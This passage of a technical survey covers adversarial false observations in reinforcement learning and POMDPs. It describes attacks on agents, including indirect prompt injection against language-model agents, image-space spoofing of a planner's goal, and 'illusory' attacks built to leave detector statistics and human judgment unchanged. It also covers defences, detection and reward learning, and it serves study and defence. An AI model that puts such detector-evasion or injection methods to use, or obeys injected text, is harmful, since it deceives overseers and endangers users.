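For larger problems, researchers trained neural networks and tested them mainly on simulated robots and Atari games. They nearly always assumed that the adversary could change each sensor reading or pixel by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, and that the agent could train without being attacked.

*Smoothing*, which follows directly from the bound, penalizes the agent during training for the largest change in its action probabilities that any permitted false state could cause. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments, an ordinary agent won Pong 21–0, but lost 0–21 when an attacker changed each pixel by at most 1 part in 255. A smoothed agent still won 21–0 under the same attack. Smoothing also raised a simulated humanoid robot's reward under the strongest attack from 884 to 6,074.

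Smoothing relies on the same action being right in neighbouring states. This is often true for a walking robot, but not for the voicemail system, where the two possible outputs require opposite actions. A fully smoothed voicemail system would do the same thing after either output, so asking the user would not help it choose.

Smoothing also does little to limit the damage when an attack gets through. In *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) attacked several agents in a highway-driving simulator, where each scored about 22 without attacks. In their example, attacks changed a smoothed agent's action only 5% of the time, but its score dropped to 4.2. Attacks changed the action of one of their own agents 60% of the time, but it still scored 20.1. They had trained this agent to avoid situations where a wrong action would greatly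 reduce its score, for instance by leaving more room around other vehicles.

Zhang and colleagues' 2021 method trains an adversary against the current agent, then the agent against the current adversary, and repeats. They gave some agents a recurrent network so that these agents could use memory. For each type of training, they built 21 agents, subjected them to six kinds of attack, and reported the agent with the median robustness.

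| Training | Half-cheetah robot: no attack | Half-cheetah: worst attack | Ant robot: no attack | Ant: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,117 | −660 | 5,687 | −872 |
| Ordinary, with memory | 5,609 | −886 | 5,696 | −513 |
| Smoothing | 3,632 | 3,028 | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| Learned adversary | 5,417 | 2,170 | 4,894 | 33 |
| Learned adversary, with memory | 5,766 | 2,485 | 5,612 | 716 |
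| Learned adversary, with memory and smoothing | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,359 | 3,765 |

Memory helped only agents trained against an adversary. The negative scores mean that the learned adversary made the robots run backwards, whereas earlier attacks had mostly made them stop. Smoothing halved the half-cheetah's reward when there was no attack, and the combination avoided most of that loss. Rewards under attack varied widely between episodes, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little.

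The weakness of this defence is that it prepares the agent only for the adversary it trained with. When Belaire and colleagues added random noise to the observations of a later agent of this type, its score on the half-cheetah task fell from 6,289 to 3,414. Two agents trained without any particular adversary scored about the same with noise as without it.

### Keeping a belief about a liar

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) describes an agent that tracks which true states could lie behind each report, which neither smoothing nor adversarial training does explicitly. An ordinary POMDP belief needs an observation function, and the agent doesn't know the adversary's, so it keeps a set of possible states without probabilities. The set begins with every state within $\epsilon$ of the first report. After each action, the agent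 works out which states it could have reached from the set, then keeps only those within $\epsilon$ of the new report. It chooses the action with the highest worst-case value over the states left in the set.

In the voicemail system this set always contains both "save" and "delete", because asking doesn't change the user's wish and the forger can fake either answer. The agent would save without asking, since the worst result is −10 for saving and −20 for deleting. This is the sensible choice, but the agent reaches it without using the fact that 65% of users want to keep their messages.

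The set of possible states can shrink quickly when actions move the agent around. In a grid where the agent had to find gold and avoid a bomb, their method averaged 176 points under a strong attack, while an ordinary agent scored −53 and a smoothed one −100. Both parts of the method mattered, since pessimism alone scored −71 and tracking the state alone scored 46. In Pong, an image-generating model cleaned up the altered frames. Cleaning alone scored 18.8 out of 21 and the full method scored 19.3, so pessimism added almost nothing. These averages come from only ten episodes each.

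Sun and Zheng proved that the loss from pessimism grows at most in proportion to $\epsilon$. The adversary can move the report up to $\epsilon$ from the true state, and the agent then considers states up to $\epsilon$ from the report, so the worst state it considers can be up to $2\epsilon$ from the true one. Sun and Zheng left open whether an attacker could manipulate the belief itself.

Tracking only a set of candidate states means treating every possible lie as equally credible. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, instead gave each candidate state a probability based on how useful the lie would have been to the adversary. Suppose the agent sees report $s_o$ and the true state might be $s$. If another false report would have disrupted the agent's behaviour in $s$ much more, the adversary would probably have sent that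 one instead, so $s$ becomes less likely. The method still relies on a guess about the adversary, but it doesn't require training with one.

The agent then learns to limit its *adversarial counterfactual error*, the difference between what its policy would earn if the report were true and nobody interfered, and what it can expect given its belief about the true state. Since that quantity is hard to compute, they add up the difference in immediate rewards over time:

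$$\delta(s_o, b) = R(s_o, \pi) - R(b, \pi) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s_o', b')\right]$$

In the voicemail system, deleting after a "delete" report would earn 5 if the report were true. If the agent's belief in "save" is $b$, deleting earns $5 - 25b$ on average, so the error for that step is $25b$. At a belief of 0.347 the error is 8.7 points, which is a strong reason not to delete yet. Training subtracts a multiple of the error from the usual objective, and the size of the multiple determines how much ordinary performance the agent gives up for safety.

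The table shows rewards on four simulated robots against an adversary that plans several steps ahead.

| Defence | Half-cheetah | Walker | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −388 | 427 | 167 | −121 |
| Smoothing (RADIAL) | 3,441 | 3,703 | 2,288 | 2,567 |
| Planning for the worst case (WocaR) | 4,148 | 3,895 | 2,387 | 2,779 |
| Counterfactual error | 4,478 | 4,931 | 2,580 | 3,205 |
| Several policies, adapting after deployment (Protected) | 4,411 | 5,803 | 2,896 | 4,312 |

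The last method had the best result on three of the four robots, but Belaire and colleagues leave it out of their ranking because it switches among several policies based on how each performs over as many as 800 complete runs against the adversary. A self-driving car can't crash repeatedly while it learns which policy to use. Without that adaptation, the method did worse than the counterfactual method on all four robots.

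### Forgeries that change the scene

Methods still commonly assume a limit on how far an adversary can change each observation. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) makes this assumption, as does most of the work it builds on. A guarantee covers only the changes it allows for, including in recent efforts to certify a minimum level of performance, such as *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026).

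In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier defences looked strong because the attacks were weak. Small changes spread over every pixel make an image noisy but leave the pedestrians where they are. Their attack uses an image-generating model to produce a realistic picture of a different situation. In one version, the pedestrian in front of a car disappears. In another, the camera images suggest that the car has already passed the crossing, and each false picture follows plausibly from the one before.

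The attack defeated every defence tested and cut the agents' rewards by more than half in several environments. Sun and Zheng's belief set depends on every report being within $\epsilon$ of the true state. If a report is off by more than that, the set may exclude the true state, and a pessimistic choice over the set then guards against the worst outcome in states the agent isn't in.

Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the agent's policy and defences and always sees the true state. Few real attackers would know all of this, but the results show that robustness to small changes in observations is weak evidence of robustness to convincing ones.

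### A planner that learned its own model

These experiments mostly attacked agents that map observations straight to actions. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent is safer if it plans by predicting the consequences of its actions. The paper used LeWorldModel, a system that learns from images how a scene changes in response to actions. An encoder turns each image into a list of 192 numbers. The planner encodes the current camera view and a picture of the goal, then searches for actions whose predicted outcome has an encoding close to that of the goal. It keeps no probabilities over hidden states, so in effect it treats the encoder's output as certain to be right.

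The researchers changed each pixel of the goal picture by at most 4 of the 255 brightness levels, too little for people to see. They chose the changes to make the encoder register an object in the wrong place, and left the rest of the system unchanged. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Task | No attack | Change of up to 4 levels | Up to 8 levels | Random noise, up to 8 levels |
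|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 87.0 | 32.3 | 21.3 | 87.7 |
| Moving between two rooms | 86.0 | 38.4 | 30.0 | 87.2 |
| Reaching with an arm | 61.2 | 29.6 | 26.0 | 60.4 |
| Moving a cube | 70.0 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 70.8 |

Random noise of twice the size did no harm, so a designer who tested this system's tolerance with ordinary sensor noise would have concluded that it was safe.

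The planner worked well throughout. Success on the block task fell to 35.3% with the smaller change. With the larger change, the block ended up closer to the false goal than to the true one in 65% of attempts at the first task. Changing the live camera images, which corrupts the system's estimate of the present state, was about as harmful as changing the goal picture, which corrupts its goal. The goal picture is the easier target because an adversary needs to alter it only once, before the task begins, and the system's built-in monitor never checks it.

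The attack reduced performance least on the cube task, although the false goal misled the encoder just as much. In 73% of attempts the cube was already close enough to its goal at the start, so the planner had little left to do. As in the POMDP calculations, a forged observation does harm only to the extent that the right action depends on it.

The attack has limits. Bhosikar and colleagues had the encoder's weights, which are public, and altered digital images rather than physical objects. They also used the simulator to create the false scene, and they tested the planner with no defence beyond the system's own checks. But developers increasingly share such models, and anyone who uses a public encoder gives attackers access to its weights.

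### Text as a forged observation

An agent built on a language model often reads web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote. An attacker can place instructions in that text for the agent to read, which security researchers call *indirect prompt injection*. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of 206 works on the security of such agents, models the agent as a POMDP and the injected text as a malicious observation. The text shifts the agent's belief away from the true state, which changes the action that looks best.

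Suppose a stranger leaves a message on the voicemail system that includes the words "this is the owner, please delete this". The stranger could say this whatever the user wants, so the words have the same probability under "save" and "delete", and the system's belief in "save" should stay at 0.65. If the system recorded the words as the user's answer, it would lower that belief to 0.347. The system therefore needs to know who spoke the words to make the correct update.

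Conventional software keeps this distinction by separating the data it processes from the instructions it follows. Mostafavi argues that this separation breaks down in language-model agents, because the user's requests, the program's logic and the content of a web page all reach the model as ordinary language. An injected sentence can therefore give the agent false information about the state and also a new task, which in a POMDP would amount to replacing the reward.

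The state-adversarial MDP is a poor fit for language-model agents. Its results assume that the adversary must choose false observations from a set $B(s)$, but no such limit exists for text that anyone can write. They also assume that a defender can calculate the policy's response to each observation, but small changes in wording can lead a language model to call a different tool. Mostafavi points out that this variability also helps attackers get past filters that look for known phrases. Most of these agents keep a transcript and never compute a belief, so the POMDP is better at describing failures than at predicting how often they happen. The survey organises known attacks and defences, but its POMDP does not provide a measured failure rate for any particular agent.

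The harm an injection causes depends on what the agent can do. In a chatbot it produces a bad answer, but if the agent can run commands and reach company accounts, the same text can lead it to leak data or give the attacker control of the machine. Many of the defences that Mostafavi recommends limit the actions that can follow when a false observation gets through. In one design, a model that cannot take actions reads the untrusted text, and a separate model acts. Others give the agent only the permissions its task requires, or run its commands in an isolated environment.

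In POMDP terms, these measures reduce the loss from a wrong belief without making the belief more accurate. The voicemail designers could similarly keep deleted messages in a bin for a month, so that a wrong deletion loses 3 points instead of 20. The best policy would then require less evidence and would delete after a single forged "delete", but the forger could make the user lose only 4 points instead of 22.

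## Detecting false observations

A robust policy gives up some performance to guard against false observations, even when no one is sending them. A designer can also try to detect tampering and give up performance only when there is evidence of it.

### A test between two hypotheses

A detector has to choose between two explanations of the outputs on record. Under the first, they came from the nominal model, which gives a sequence of outputs the probability $P_0$. Under the second, someone altered them, and the sequence has a different probability, $P_1$. The *log-likelihood ratio* measures how far the record favours the second explanation:

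$$\Lambda = \log \frac{P_1(o_1, \dots, o_n)}{P_0(o_1, \dots, o_n)}$$

The detector raises an alarm when $\Lambda$ passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer attacks.

How well even this test can do depends on how different the two distributions are. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, $D(P_0 \| P_1)$, the average of $\log (P_0/P_1)$ over sequences from the nominal model. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $\beta$ the share of attacks the detector misses, then any detector must satisfy

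$$\alpha \log \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha) \log \frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; D(P_0 \| P_1)$$

When the divergence is zero, the left side must also be zero, which requires $\alpha = 1-\beta$. The detector is then equally likely to raise an alarm with or without an attack, so it does no better than raising alarms at random with probability $\alpha$.

If the divergence is above zero, each independent message adds to the total, so the attack can be detected from a long enough record. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) justifies attacks that keep the divergence small by using the Chernoff–Stein lemma, which relates the divergence to the probability of detection over a long record. This relationship is looser over short records, and *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) warns that the divergence may then be the wrong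 measure.

### How much one dialogue can show

Suppose a forger on the voicemail line replaces one answer in four with "delete". The share of messages whose first output is "delete" rises from 37.5% to 53.1%, which gives a divergence of 0.049 per message. By the bound above, a designer who counts only first outputs and accepts 3% false alarms and 10% missed attacks needs at least 43 messages. The likelihood-ratio test needs about 100. Over 100 messages, the three-question policy deletes about 17 that the user wanted to keep, compared with 5 without the forger.

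A forger who changes every answer to "delete" is easier to catch, as long as the forging continues. Without forgery, the first two outputs for a message are both "delete" with probability 0.65 × 0.2² + 0.35 × 0.7², or about 20%. This would happen for three messages in a row less than 1% of the time. But by then the system has deleted all three, and on average the user wanted to keep about two of them.

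A forger who forges only one message leaves no pattern to find. An alarm that goes off after two "delete" outputs would flag one honest message in five. If one message in a thousand is forged, a flagged message has only a 0.5% chance of being forged. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) attacked a controller in a simulated power system and reached a similar conclusion. The false observations were detectable in aggregate over a time series, but a useful defence has to recognise a small number of them, and operators may start to ignore a detector that is often wrong.

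### An attack that leaves the record unchanged

A better-informed forger can stay hidden for as long as the attack lasts. Of every 100 messages, users want to save 65 and delete 35, and without forgery the first output is "delete" for 37.5 of them on average. Suppose the forger knows what each user wants. It shows "save" for all 35 messages that users want to delete, and "delete" for 37.5 of the 65 they want to save. The overall rate of "delete" is unchanged, but every "delete" is now false. After a "delete", the system's belief that the user wants to save is 0.347, while the true probability is 1.

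The forger can continue this way through the second and third questions, so that every sequence of outputs is exactly as common as usual. The three-question policy then still deletes 27% of messages, but they are all messages the user wanted, and its average reward falls from +0.37 to −8.5. A detector that uses only the outputs cannot detect the forgery, because the outputs have the same distribution with or without it. A forger who did not need to stay hidden could push the average down to −19.5.

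*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) defines this kind of attack in general terms. The adversary minimizes the victim's expected reward while keeping the divergence between the victim's normal and attacked experience below a limit $\epsilon$. The paper calls the attack a *perfect illusory attack* when $\epsilon = 0$. The divergence covers whole sequences of observations and actions, so the false observations have to be consistent over time as well as look normal individually. Most earlier work limited the size of each change instead, which doesn't ensure that.

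Their smallest example has a single decision. The world starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The victim sees the state, picks one of two actions and receives a reward that depends on the state and the action.

| | What the victim sees | How often the rarer state appears | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | The true state | 1/3 | 1 |
| Unrestricted attack | Always the wrong state | 2/3 | 0 |
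| Perfect illusory attack | The wrong state whenever the rarer one is true, and half the time when the commoner one is | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The expected rewards are consistent with, for example, a game in which the right action gives a reward of 2 in the rarer state and 1/2 in the more common one, and a wrong action gives nothing. Under the illusory attack, the victim then gets a reward only when the more common state is both true and observed, which happens with probability 1/3 and gives 1/2. The unrestricted attack does slightly more harm, but it doubles how often the victim observes the rarer state, so a victim who plays repeatedly will notice.

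For longer tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, Franzmeyer and colleagues found a simple attack. The adversary shows the victim a mirror image of the true starting position, which is just as likely as the true one. From then on, it simulates how the mirrored system would respond to the victim's actions and shows the victim the result. The victim's actions balance the simulated pole while the real one falls.

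This requires an exact model of how the system moves. A real adversary would first have to learn one, perhaps by eavesdropping, and any error in it would leave evidence of the attack. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a victim that has learned the values of its actions but has no model of the system. It looks for detection guarantees that hold as the record of the attack grows without limit. Such guarantees are of little use to a user whose message is gone after two questions.

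### What detectors and people noticed

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their illusory attacks on four simulated control tasks. The victim had a detector trained on normal runs and set to raise a false alarm in 3% of them. It caught nearly every run under earlier attacks, which were not designed to avoid detection. It flagged less than 4% of runs under illusory attacks, about the same rate as for normal runs.

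The hidden attacks still did a lot of harm, though usually less than the visible ones. A simulated half-cheetah robot that normally scored about 2,600 scored −240 under an illusory attack and −1,640 under a visible one. On the hopper, a one-legged robot, the perfect illusory attack only cut the score from 958 to 679. When the researchers assumed that the victim could escape harm in any run where the detector raised an alarm, the earlier attacks did almost no damage and the illusory ones did the most.

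They also showed ten graduate students short clips of two of the tasks and asked whether each system behaved like the one in an introductory video. The students called more than 80% of the clips with earlier attacks suspicious, compared with about a third of both the clips with illusory attacks and the normal clips. With so few people and so many false suspicions, the study could have missed a modest difference between illusory attacks and normal clips, but it gives no reason to think that a person watching would notice attacks that the detector missed.

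### Explanations based on the same readings

Some developers give the operator a written explanation of what the agent believes and why it acted. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested whether such explanations reveal false readings. Their agent tracked electricity demand on the German grid with an explicit Gaussian belief and adjusted generation to match. At each hourly step, a language model received the old belief, the new reading, the new belief and the action, and wrote the operator a one-sentence explanation.

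The researchers added 600 megawatts to every demand reading for ten steps. The agent's belief moved partway toward the false reading each time, and by the tenth step it was 490 megawatts too high. They ran the test with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini. In 30 explanations, no model called the readings doubtful or recommended a check. GPT-4o described the agent's response to the false demand as routine.

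The 0 out of 30 result is limited evidence that the models can't detect false readings. The prompt told them to explain why the agent chose its action and to concentrate on practical implications, "not the math". The false readings were off by only about one and a half times the agent's normal error of 403 megawatts, and Raval and colleagues tried no other size. They also didn't run a simple statistical detector on the same data, so a shift this small may not have been detectable by any method. They counted only explicit warnings and have not yet recounted with a looser standard that includes remarks that the reading was unusually high.

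Still, the explainer had only the false reading and the belief computed from it, and the two agreed. Raval and colleagues suggest giving it a separate demand estimate, for example from the grid operator, and telling it to report any disagreement. They haven't tested this.

### A second channel and confirmation

Checking again through the same channel may add nothing. *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* (2026) proves this for agents that retrieve documents and pass them through several checkpoints. If every checkpoint uses the same memoryless detector, and a planted document gives the detector the same input each time, the later checkpoints catch only what the first one caught. The same is true of asking the voicemail user again over a line that someone controls.

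Confirmation is the standard remedy for accidental errors. According to Williams, confirming ("Was that Boston?") before committing makes a system more reliable but lengthens the dialogue. Yes/no answers are also easier to recognise. In commercial systems at AT&T, recognisers got 92.1% of them right, compared with 77.6% of answers that named a city and state. Neither advantage helps against a forger, who can fake the confirmation too.

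So the confirmation should use a channel that the forger doesn't control. Suppose the voicemail system can send a prompt to an app on the user's phone. The answer is always right, but each prompt interrupts the user, so it subtracts 5 points, as much as a correctly handled message earns. The table gives average rewards per message.

| Policy | Honest line | Forger who keeps the record unchanged | Most damaging forger |
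|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three voice questions | +0.37 | −8.5 | −19.5 |
| The same, with an app prompt before any deletion | +0.19 | −3.2 | −6.5 |
| App prompt for every message, no voice questions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Save at once | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Asking the user to confirm deletions loses 0.18 points per message when the line is not under attack, and it prevents every wrong deletion. Under attack, the remaining losses come from the questions, the confirmation prompts and the unwanted messages that the system keeps. Confirming deletions makes more sense than confirming saves because the user can still delete a saved message later.

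The prompts also expose the forger who keeps the voice record unchanged. On an honest line, users confirm 83% of the deletions that the system proposes, but under this forger they refuse every one. Three refusals in a row happen by chance on an honest line about once in 200 times. The system proposes a deletion on 27% of messages, so three refusals take about 11 messages under the forger. A forger who also kept refusals at their usual rate could cause no more wrong deletions than the recogniser already causes. Because the proportions of the two kinds of user are fixed, this forger could cause no more wrong saves either, so the attack would do no harm.

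All this depends on the second channel being independent. If the forger has also taken over the phone, the app adds nothing.

### Letting trust change the plan

A system can keep a running estimate of how much to trust each source and use it in planning, instead of waiting for an alarm. In a POMDP, the natural way to do this is to include the source's honesty in the hidden state, as *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* does with an attacker's intentions. Suppose the voicemail designers assign a 1% probability to a forged line, which turns every answer into "delete" for the whole call. After two "delete" outputs on the first message, the belief in "save" is 0.157, compared with 0.132 if the model ignores forged lines. The higher belief is just enough for the system to ask again. A third "delete" lowers it to 0.087, and the system deletes the message. But the probability of a forged line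 is now 7.5%, and it carries over to the second message. There, the belief in "save" never falls below 0.28 however many "delete" outputs arrive, so the system doesn't delete that message.

This protects the user starting with the second message, and only against a forger whose behavior the designers specified. A forger who keeps the record unchanged would leave the estimate at 1%.

Other systems estimate trust from several kinds of evidence. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) considers vehicles or robots that share sensor data, and keeps a probability distribution over how trustworthy each agent and each tracked object is. No sensor measures trust directly, so it uses hand-written functions to turn the sensor data into a trust value and a confidence in that value. The trust estimates depend on how well these functions capture dishonesty.

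*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of using trust in planning. The simulation had 35 driverless taxis serving real demand recorded in San Francisco. Hostile taxis reported false positions near waiting passengers, were assigned to them and never picked them up. To avoid detection, they limited how far a reported position could be from the true one. A single hostile taxi was enough to make the backlog of waiting and cancelled requests keep growing.

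The monitor gave each taxi two scores. One measured how reliable its reported position looked, calibrated on recordings of real GPS forgery and averaged over 67 minutes. The other compared completed pickups with requests that expired or that the taxi held without serving. The system permanently removed a taxi from the planner's fleet if either score was bad, and kept it if the results were unclear. The position score caught large falsifications early. Small ones took longer to detect because the monitor had to wait for missed pickups. Using both scores left the fewest hostile taxis in service.

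Removing hostile taxis mattered most for a planner that simulates the next several minutes before it assigns each taxi. It simulated hostile taxis as if they would do their jobs, which could make it perform worse than the simple rule it was meant to improve on. Even after the monitor removed the hostile taxis, planning 10 minutes ahead could leave the system unstable because of the backlog from before detection. Planning 20 minutes ahead stabilised it. With 49 honest taxis, one hostile taxi and a 30-minute horizon, the planner again beat the simple rule.

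Like the app, the position score needs a reference that the adversary can't alter. Francos and colleagues used the taxi's true position in their simulation, and they note that a real fleet would need redundant sensors or some other trusted source. They didn't test a hostile taxi that serves some passengers to keep its score up. The monitor can also flag an honest taxi because of a traffic jam. Since wrongly removing a taxi also shrinks the fleet, Francos and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as quarantining the taxi, giving it lower priority for new jobs or letting it return after further checks.

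### What to do after an alarm

Detecting a false observation is useful only if the system can then do something safer. In *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018) trained one policy for normal conditions and another for attacks, with a supervisor that switches between them when rewards differ from what the current policy should earn. This needs no model of the attack, but they acknowledge that the agent has to receive a bad reward before it can detect one. The voicemail system never sees its rewards, so it couldn't use this method. An agent that computes its reward from the same forged observations would have no warning either.

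For voicemail, the safe fallback is to stop listening to the line and use the app for every message, which is worth 0. On an honest line, switching to the fallback gives up 0.37 points per message. Under a forger who turns every answer into "delete", the three-question policy loses an average of 13.25 points per message. Switching is therefore better once the probability of such a forger passes about 3%. If that probability starts at 1%, one message with three "delete" outputs raises it above this threshold. If it starts at 0.1%, the same outputs raise it only to 0.8%, so the system should keep using the three-question policy.

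With such a low threshold, most alarms are false, so the agent must be able to use the fallback often without losing much reward. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) describes a POMDP for defending industrial control systems in which the reward includes penalties for false positives and for changing the defences too often. The hard safety limits are outside this trade-off, and a separate shield always enforces them, whatever the agent believes about the attack.

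## Learning the reward from people

All the remedies so far assume that the reward is known. The voicemail designers could specify theirs with a few numbers, but nobody can do that for every outcome that matters to the user of a larger assistant. Designers instead estimate the reward from what people do or prefer, and the planner uses this *learned reward* as if it were the true one.

### Learning from demonstrations

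*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behavior. Most methods assume that both the expert and the learner see the full state. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, describe how Choi and Kim extended the classical methods to POMDPs in 2011. Choi and Kim considered a learner that has the expert's whole policy and the harder case of a learner that has only recorded trajectories. Because planning in a POMDP is so demanding, they could test their methods only on fairly simple problems.

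Suppose the voicemail designers know every number except the penalty for deleting a message the user wanted. They watch a skilled operator handle messages one at a time, working from the recogniser's output. The operator asks again after one "delete" output and deletes the message after two. Asking again after one output is better only if the penalty is above about 5.6 points, and deleting after two is better only if it is below about 21. The demonstrations therefore narrow the penalty to a range, which contains the true value of 20.

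Now suppose the operator hears the callers directly, asks once, understands the answer and does what the caller wants. If the designers assume that the operator had only the recogniser's output, they will think the operator trusts a single "delete", which makes sense only if the penalty is below 5.6, and a penalty of 5 would fit every demonstration.

Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023) call this mismatch *information asymmetry* and measure its effect in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as reaching a target or taking a step. Their algorithm computes a policy for the current weights, then raises the weights of the features that the expert collected more of than the policy does. Infinitely many rewards and policies can match the expert in this way, so they choose the matching policy that acts most randomly.

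In one maze experiment, the learner saw only the walls around it. An expert that saw the whole maze earned 48.22 on average, and one with a partial view like the learner's earned 47.83. Although the experts were almost equally good, a learner without memory did 57% worse when it learned from the one with the full view. With ten memory nodes, it did 18% worse. A likely reason is that the expert with the full view went straight to the exit, which a learner can't do if it can't tell similar corridors apart.

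The drop almost vanished when the researchers also gave the learner a rule to stay out of the maze's bad cells with probability at least 0.9. In a harder game, where the agent had to reach an exit without being seen, the learner failed without such a rule and found an optimal policy with one. The rule helps because it is a part of the task that somebody could write down. The method also needs the true transition and observation functions, so it can't correct for a recogniser that the designers have misjudged.

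### Learning from comparisons

Designers can also show people two outcomes and ask which they prefer. The usual model of the answers is *Boltzmann rationality*. If $G(\xi)$ is the total reward, or *return*, of a course of events $\xi$, a person prefers $\xi$ to $\xi'$ with probability

$$P(\xi \succ \xi') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(G(\xi)-G(\xi'))}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how consistently people pick the better outcome. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost never pick the worse one.

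In the voicemail system, finding an unwanted message still in the mailbox is worth −10 and losing a wanted one −20. If $\beta$ is 0.1, 73% of answers prefer keeping the unwanted message. The designers can recover the difference in reward by taking the logarithm of 0.73/0.27, which is about 1, and dividing it by 0.1 to get 10 points. They can estimate the size of the difference only because people answer inconsistently. If $\beta$ were 1, about one answer in 22,000 would favor losing the wanted message, so a realistic survey would show which outcome is worse but not by how much.

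With perfect data, this procedure recovers everything that planning needs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest form of the argument. The formula is one-to-one, so each choice probability fixes the difference between two returns, and all the differences together fix the return function up to an added constant. That constant doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does the scale of the returns, which is also undetermined if $\beta$ is unknown. The result assumes that people choose according to the formula and that the evaluator sees everything that happened (the next section takes up evaluators who see only part of it). Lang and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality false in practice but optimistic, because they expect real people to cause problems at least as bad as the model predicts.

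The data may leave the reward function ambiguous. Suppose the designers subtract 2 points from every save and every delete, right or wrong. Each message ends with exactly one of these actions, so without discounting, every conversation about a message loses the same 2 points and no comparison changes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues such transformations for many kinds of data. It treats ambiguity as harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Comparisons also don't determine the reward for transitions that can't happen in the setting where people made the comparisons. If the designers later add an action that forwards messages to a colleague, the learned reward for forwarding could be anything.

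### What a wrong penalty does

Suppose the designers settle on −5 for a wrong deletion, as the operator with good hearing led them to do. The best policy for one message is then to ask once and obey the answer. Its expected reward is −1 + 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 2 when the user wants "save" and −0.5, as before, when the user wants "delete". This policy averages +1.125 per message under the learned reward but −0.825 under the true reward. The best policy for the true reward earns about +0.55, so the regret is about 1.4 points per message. Even saving every message without asking would do better than the learned policy.

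The system deletes 13 wanted messages in every 100, where the right policy deletes 3, because one of its six reward figures is wrong. Its beliefs are accurate and its planning is exact, but the wrong figure sets the penalty for deleting a wanted message too low, so the planner chooses a policy that deletes more of them.

### Why a good fit to the data is not enough

The designers would normally test a learned reward on held-out data, and this one could pass. If the data come from a system that immediately saves every message, they contain no wrong deletions, so the learned reward's average error on them is zero whatever value it assigns to wrong deletions.

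A bound on regret therefore has to use other averages. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of policy $\pi$, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the best policy for the learned reward $\hat R$. Since $\hat\pi$ looks at least as good as $\pi^*$ under $\hat R$, the true loss can't exceed the sum of the two policies' misestimates:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_t |R-\hat R|\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t |R-\hat R|\Big]$$

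The first average is taken over what happens under $\hat\pi$, a policy that didn't exist when people gave their feedback, and neither average is taken over the training data. In the voicemail system, the first average is 15 × 0.13 = 1.95 points and the second is about 0.5. An error measured on the training data bounds the regret only if the data contain every outcome nearly as often as the new policy produces it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this mismatch a *reward-model generalization gap* and treats it as distribution shift.

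Language-model developers face this problem in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They first train a model to imitate good responses, then collect people's choices between pairs of its responses and fit a *reward model* to those choices. Finally, they train the language model to increase its reward-model score, usually minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As training proceeds, the responses become less like the ones people compared.

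RLHF may miss the best policy, even with unlimited feedback and training, if no reward model of the chosen kind can reproduce human preferences exactly (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Unlimited comparisons of the starting model's responses then lead to the reward model that errs least on those responses, which is generally not the one that errs least on the trained model's responses.

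They propose to reuse the old comparisons with new weights. A comparison between a preferred response $a_w$ and a rejected response $a_l$ to prompt $s$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi^i(a_w \mid s)\,\pi^i(a_l \mid s)}{\pi^1(a_w \mid s)\,\pi^1(a_l \mid s)}$$

where $\pi^1$ is the starting model and $\pi^i$ the current one. Comparisons that the current model would be likely to produce count for more. The method needs no new labels, and in summarisation and chatbot experiments it beat standard RLHF. However, the bound on its error grows with the largest weight, which increases as the two models move apart. It also can't supply missing evidence. No weighting of the voicemail records would reveal the penalty for wrong deletions if they contain none.

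### Reward models under pressure

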